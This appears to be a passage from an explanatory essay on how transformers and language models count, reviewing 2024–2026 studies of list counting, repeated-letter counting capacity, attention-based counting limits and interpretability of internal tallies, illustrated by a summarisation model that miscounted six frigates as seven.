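In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea differently. They argue that learning how a system works should help a network with new tasks about that system. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict the orbits of planets from geometric patterns, but Isaac Newton's laws also explained the forces behind those orbits and applied to much else.

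They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation. Then they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to

m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)). The same search found Newton's law when they applied it to a model that had received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

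The test may be a little unfair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass cancels out of its acceleration, so a network can predict orbits very well without knowing it. But this can't explain why three of the five formulas leave out the distance, which can be calculated directly from the positions the network receives.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They fine-tuned networks on small sets of games with made-up labels that depended only on the board position. A network that relies on the board position should give two games the same label whenever they lead to the same position, and often give different labels when they don't. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained to predict legal moves scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. A transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the training had not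 helped.

The networks appeared to have learned just enough about the board to do their original task. When the researchers fine-tuned one network to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places, but the wrong board often allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. Training had rewarded only legal moves, and two boards with the same legal moves give the same loss.

This is compatible with the earlier work on OthelloGPT. A readout or an intervention tests what a trained network contains and uses for its original task, while Vafa and colleagues tested what it relies on when learning a new one. Their test is more demanding, and fine-tuning may also damage or bypass something the network had before. The test is still useful in practice, because networks that did better on it also did better on new tasks, such as judging which player had more discs.

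The simplest example is close to a counting task. A marker moves left or right along a line of up to five positions, and the network has to predict which moves are legal, which requires a tally that goes up and down by one. With five positions, every network's top prediction was always legal. But the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68 on the two measures, compared with 0.78 and 0.92 for an LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time. Perfect behaviour on a task that calls for a tally therefore doesn't prove that the network would use one on other tasks.

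### How much the explanations cover

Researchers have almost completely worked out the procedure of only one network described here, which has one layer and does one kind of sum. Nanda and colleagues point out that even this analysis took a lot of manual work, and that their measures apply only to that task.

Accounts of language models are less complete. According to a companion paper on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's method holds the attention patterns fixed, so it can't show why the model attends to one token and not another. That would be a serious gap in a study of ship counting, where the network has to pick the frigates out of an article. Some of Anthropic's interventions also worked only when the researchers set features unnaturally high. Making the model give a synonym where the prompt asked for an opposite took about six times the features' normal strength, which suggests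 that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

People also tend to find what they are looking for. Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons into types of rule they had identified themselves, and they acknowledge that the model may divide the task differently.

A mechanism that explains some inputs may not explain others. Nikankin and colleagues identified their mechanism using problems that the model solved correctly, and about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J represents numbers from 100 upwards differently from smaller ones. Their helix also explained division and multiplication less well than addition. Other models that split numbers into single digits must need additional steps.

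Researchers could also try these methods on PEGASUS. They could save the network's activity for the article with five frigates, insert parts of it while the network processes the article with six, and check whether "Seven" changes to "five". If it did, those parts would carry a number that the network uses. Repeating the experiment after editing the sentence about the carrier would help show whether that number is a count of frigates or of appearances of "HMS".

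## How far language models can count in 2026

PEGASUS produced a number only when a summary needed one. Researchers now ask language models to count directly, using two kinds of task. In one, the items differ, like the names of the ships. In the other, the same item repeats, such as a row of the letter "a". A model that writes out its working can tick off different names one by one, but it has no way to mark its place in a row of identical letters.

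### Lists of different items

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven publicly available models lists of 3 to 15 items and asked them to reply with only the number of items. The lists contained common English words, rare English words, words in another language, words in a mixture of scripts, or random strings of letters and digits. Every model received the same 1,300 prompts, 20 for each kind of list at each length.

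The table shows how often four of the models were right on lists of common words, such as "beach door window letter bird". The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Items in the list | Qwen 2.5 32B | Gemma 2 27B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 55% | 100% |
| 5 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 6 | 100% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | 0% | 75% |
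| 10 | 100% | 75% | 0% | 15% |
| 11 | 5% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 75% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen 32B was right on all 20 lists of ten words but on only one of the 20 lists of eleven. It was right on 85% of the lists of fourteen, so the failures at eleven did not mark an upper limit. When the right answer was odd, it tended to give an even number, such as 12 for eleven words and 14 for fifteen. A procedure that adds one for each item would not favour even numbers.

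Gemma 27B had a similar preference for even numbers, but a smaller Gemma model did not, so one can't predict a model's errors from its family alone. Llama's wrong answers were nearly always too low, and OLMo's clustered on a few middling numbers such as 11.

All seven models did better on the random strings than on the common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, although the random strings had about four times as many tokens per item. A common explanation for counting errors is that a model processes tokens rather than words and miscounts when a word consists of several, but this would make the random strings harder. Random strings also look less alike than ordinary words, which may have helped.

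Ship names such as "HMS Chatham" have two words, so it matters whether a model counts items or words. Ait Hou and colleagues tested Qwen 32B on lists that included one two-word item, such as "new york". When the number of items was even, the model answered with the number of items 65% to 78% of the time and the number of words at most 12.5% of the time. Results for lists with an odd number of items are ambiguous, because the number of words is then even and the model prefers even answers.

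### A count that does not reach the answer

Ait Hou and colleagues also fitted linear readouts to each model's activity just before it answered. When a model was wrong, the readout still recovered the right number 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Readouts fitted to shuffled numbers were right about 7% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models usually have the count but lose it at a late stage.

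A simpler explanation is that the readout followed the length of the text. Most common words are single tokens, so a list of eleven words is about eleven tokens long, and following length would have worked equally well. The readout also failed outside the range it was fitted to. When the researchers fitted it to lists of 3 to 10 items, it gave about ten for every list of 11 to 15 and was never right. When they left out only one length, such as 12, it was right on that length more than 70% of the time. The activity therefore distinguishes between lengths within a range, but it doesn't form a scale that one can extend by equal steps.

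If the error arises late in the network, a change there might correct it. In Qwen 32B, the researchers multiplied the output of one late feed-forward block by −0.5. This corrected about 20% of the errors on lists of 11, 13 and 15 words, and 25% in a smaller Qwen model. In Gemma 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake, it corrected only 5.5%. Even in Qwen, the change made more answers wrong (182) than it corrected (84).

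Telling Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo to list the items before giving the number worked far better. All three were then right on 97% to 100% of lists of 10 to 15 items. Other written reasoning did not always help. A version of Qwen 32B trained to reason before answering was right on only 45% of the common-word lists, compared with 70% for the ordinary version.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are much weaker than today's leading ones. The results help us understand how networks miscount, but they don't show how often the best current models make such mistakes.

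### Rows of identical items

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested 205 models, many of them from 2026, though not GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The prompt asked how many times "a" occurs in a row such as "a, a, a, a". Each model got one row of every length, starting with a single letter, until it was clearly wrong more often than right. The models could not use tools. Dai and Fan tested some of them both with and without written reasoning, for 296 measurements in total.

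They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it is usually exactly right. To find it, they try every possible cut between shorter and longer rows and calculate

fit = c₁ log p₁ + w₁ log(1 − p₁) + c₂ log p₂ + w₂ log(1 − p₂)

Here c₁ and w₁ are the numbers of right and wrong answers for rows up to the cut, and p₁ is the share that are right. The symbols c₂, w₂ and p₂ mean the same for longer rows. The capacity is the cut with the highest fit, provided p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below one half.

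Suppose a model is tested on twelve rows and is wrong on the fifth and the last four. A cut after the eighth row gives a fit of −3.0, and a cut after the fourth gives −5.3, so the capacity is eight. A single accuracy for all twelve rows gives −8.2, and Dai and Fan accept a cut only if it beats this fit by more than the logarithm of the number of rows, which is 2.5 here. Using the first mistake as the limit would be misleading, because in 284 of the 296 measurements the model later got a longer row right.

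The median capacity was 50, and Claude Opus 4 had the highest, at 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 95. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 620, but its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, reached only about 157. The median rose from 35 for the few models from 2023 to 56 for those from 2026, while the amount of text that models can take in grew about eightyfold.

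Accuracy collapsed abruptly at the limit. For Claude Fable 5, it fell from 80% to 20% between rows of 313 and 345 letters. A tally that gradually became less precise would lose accuracy more slowly. If its errors followed a bell curve, it would give the exact number 80% of the time with a typical error of 0.39, and 20% of the time with a typical error of 1.97. If the typical error grew in proportion to the row's length, the row would have to become five times as long for accuracy to fall that far. The need for an exact answer therefore can't explain such a sharp drop by itself.

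Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 wrong answers beyond its counting limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low. It made the same mistake when it had to write the number in words. The last digit was usually right. Perhaps the model tracks the last digit and the approximate size separately, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds. But Gemini reasons in writing before it answers, so it may also lose the hundred in that reasoning.

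Changing the comma or the letter could greatly change how far a model counted. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). The separator should make no difference to a general counting procedure. However, models that counted far in one format generally did so in others. Across 16 models and 11 formats, differences between models explained 77% of the variation in the logarithm of capacity, and the format by itself explained 6%.

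### Why reasoning helps with one task and not the other

Dai and Fan could compare results with reasoning on and off for 77 models. The median change in capacity was zero, although the typical model produced 224 times as many tokens when it reasoned. Some models gained or lost a lot. Sixteen reached their token limit while reasoning, but quadrupling the limit for them raised the median change to only one item.

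Dai and Fan's explanation is that a model can't link a note made halfway along a row of identical letters to a place in the row. After writing "so far 40", it has no way to find the 41st letter again. In 434 of the 697 wrong attempts they examined, the final answer did not follow from the visible reasoning. Some models copied out the row, numbered the letters in their copy and kept numbering past the end of the row, in one case up to 1,000.

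The models could follow long procedures when each step had a name. Claude Sonnet 5, which had a counting capacity of 89 letters, followed a chain of nearly 300 words in which each word pointed to the next. This also explains why listing the items helped so much with ordinary words, since a model can use words like "window" and "bird" to tell how far it has counted.

When models have to answer immediately, different items can be harder to count than identical ones. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B were in both studies. Gemma counted 21 identical letters but was right on only 55% of lists of six common words. Llama counted 16 letters but was right on only 10% of lists of nine words. Part of the difference may come from the separators, because Ait Hou and colleagues used spaces, and most models in Dai and Fan's study also did worse with spaces. But Dai and Fan also found that when the letter to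 be counted was mixed with others, six publicly available models were right only 10% to 48% of the time, even for numbers far below their limits. Counting the frigates in a news article is closer to this mixed task than to counting a row of identical letters.

Dai and Fan suggest that their test measures the ability to keep track of a long task, but they say they have not shown that such tasks require counting. Capacity correlated with METR's time horizon, even after they controlled for general ability. However, they found this correlation by checking 66 benchmarks, and it is based on 24 models. Two runs of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so small differences between models mean little.

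### How a transformer can count at all

The weights in an attention step add up to one, so the step produces an average and not a total. Suppose a token attends equally to n ships and to one marker at the start of the text, and each ship contributes 1 and the marker 0. The result is

n / (n + 1)

The average is 0.833 for five ships and 0.857 for six, a difference of 0.024. The difference is about 0.0004 between 50 and 51 ships, and 0.000004 between 500 and 501. A later layer can recover the number of ships from the average, but it has to magnify smaller and smaller differences as the number grows, so an error too small to matter at five ships can make the answer wrong at 50.

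In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) proved that for a network with a single attention layer to count correctly up to L after rounding, its largest parameter vectors must grow in proportion to L. Rescaling the numbers after attention, a common extra step, reduces the growth to L^0.75, so counting a hundred times as far requires vectors about 32 times as large instead of 100 times. If the attention weights did not have to add up to one, the network could count exactly without this growth. The proofs concern which parameters would work in one layer, and they don't show which parameters training will find or what a deep network can do.

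A large vocabulary adds another difficulty, which Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) analysed in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* They asked how a transformer can find the number of times a given token occurs, and described two methods:

- **A slot for every token.** If the network represents each token by at least as many numbers as there are tokens in the vocabulary, every token can have its own slot. Attention then averages the slots, and the network reads off the one it needs. With a vocabulary the size of PEGASUS's 96,000 tokens, there are far too few slots, so tokens have to share them and disturb each other's counts.
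- **Attention to matching tokens only.** The network attends only to copies of the token in question and works out their number from how thinly its attention is spread. The feed-forward part must then become wider in proportion to the length of the text.

Small transformers trained by Yehudai and colleagues became less accurate at counting when the number of different tokens exceeded the number of slots. Gemini and Gemma models also counted less accurately as the variety of tokens grew. Variety may matter less when counting ships if earlier layers have already given every frigate the same internal mark, because the network then has only one kind of thing to count.

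Neither method guarantees that a network trained on small numbers will be able to count to larger ones. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) trained transformers with up to four layers to keep a running count of up to 50 letters, then tested them on 51 to 100. Unlike the networks in the experiments with many seeds, these had to match numbers to items. In the simplest version of the task, some of the transformers were perfect up to 50, but all scored zero beyond it, even after separate training on the sequence of numbers up to 100. They resembled a child who can recite "six" but doesn't know that six is one more than five.

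Some transformers did succeed when the count could start at a number other than one, which meant they were trained on all the numbers up to 100 but never on more than 50 letters. Which design worked depended on the form of counting. Older recurrent networks, including the LSTM, passed every test. They apply the same operation at each step, so they can easily add one to a tally. A transformer instead processes all the items at once, in a fixed number of layers.

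### Estimates and tallies inside language models

Large language models learn some counting from ordinary text. Many documents have lines of limited width, so predicting where a line ends requires knowing how many characters it already contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with lines of 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model usually predicted them correctly.

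The model estimates how many characters are in the current line. Several attention heads in the first layer each make a rough estimate from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and adjust it for unusually long or short tokens. Their outputs add up to a better estimate, which a second layer improves further. Ten internal features represent the result, each active over a range of lengths, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges widen as the line gets longer. A readout fitted after these early steps was typically off by about five characters. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activity for one length with the activity for another, the model changed its decision about whether to break the line, so it uses the estimate.

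An estimate like this, which gets rougher as numbers grow, would also be consistent with the answer "Seven" for six frigates. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on publicly available models, found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it places line breaks.

Some models seem to keep something closer to a running tally. Dai and Fan tested this in six publicly available models by replacing the activity for the last few letters of a row with activity from a row of a different length, then letting the row continue. A model keeping a tally should add the new letters to the other row's count. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b gave exactly that answer in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20, and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Beyond each model's counting limit, a readout from an early layer still rose with the true number, but one from the last layer fell.

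Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, also argues that small models hold a correct count internally but lose it before they answer. Llama 3.2 3B answered 14 when given the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces. Its leading candidate was 10 until a feed-forward block near the end of the network changed it to 14. The model answered correctly when commas replaced the spaces. The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.2 1B, because the decisive block changed the leading candidate from 12 to 8, and both are wrong. Even so, a readout fitted to 13 prompts could recover the correct count.

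Two slightly larger Qwen models counted the ten apples correctly. When Venkatesh changed the fifth word to "banana", so that the right answer was nine, one still answered ten and the other answered eight. A model that went by the length of the list would also answer ten.

### Counting with code

Yehudai and colleagues conclude that models should leave counting to other tools, such as a program they write and run. A simple program can count a list of any length by adding one for each item. People who need a number will care only whether the whole system gives the right one.

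But programmers wrote the routine that does the adding, so in this case counting is a programmed ability. The unprogrammed part is recognising that a question calls for counting and writing a program that counts the right things. For the article with six frigates, for example, a program that counted every "HMS" would wrongly include the carrier and return seven. To get six, the model has to pick out the frigates and give the program only those.

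The model may also have to copy the items into the program without mistakes. When Dai and Fan told two models to copy rows of identical letters into a tool, Gemini 3.7 Flash managed about 420 letters and Claude Sonnet 5 about 448. In longer rows, Gemini left out whole blocks and Claude repeated some letters. A program that reads the original text avoids this problem.

A model that writes a numbered list does the counting itself, using its own text as memory. It pairs each item with the next number, as counting requires, and can continue for as long as it copies the items correctly. This is a different skill from giving the total at once, and it works over a different range of list lengths. A counting score therefore means little unless researchers state whether the model could write notes or run code.

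### What follows for the five articles

None of these studies repeats the ship test. The lists of common words come closest, but those models were asked to count, whereas PEGASUS had to produce a number as part of a summary. Counting can be harder when the items appear in running text. When Ait Hou and colleagues described the items in a paragraph about a warehouse, Qwen 32B's accuracy on even numbers fell to 13%.

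A test with small numbers can establish little about whether a model can count. Gemma 27B failed on every list of 13 to 15 common words. At its measured accuracy on shorter lists, however, if it were given one list each of three, four, five and six words, it would be right on all four about half the time and appear able to count. About 40% of the time, it would be wrong only on the six-word list, which is the pattern PEGASUS produced.

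The mistake with six ships also doesn't show that PEGASUS could count only up to five, because models sometimes do better with larger numbers. OLMo was right on every list of five words but on only 55% of those with four, and Qwen 32B did better with ten than with nine. PEGASUS might have been right about eight ships, or wrong about four in another article. Liu and Zhao's description of a network that counts small numbers of items is plausible, but five summaries are too few to establish a sharp upper limit.

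The mistake is not surprising, since models about 50 times as large still miscounted six words years later when they had to answer immediately. Current models have more ways to get the number right. Almost every model that Dai and Fan tested could count more than six identical letters, and a model could probably count six ships correctly by listing their names first.
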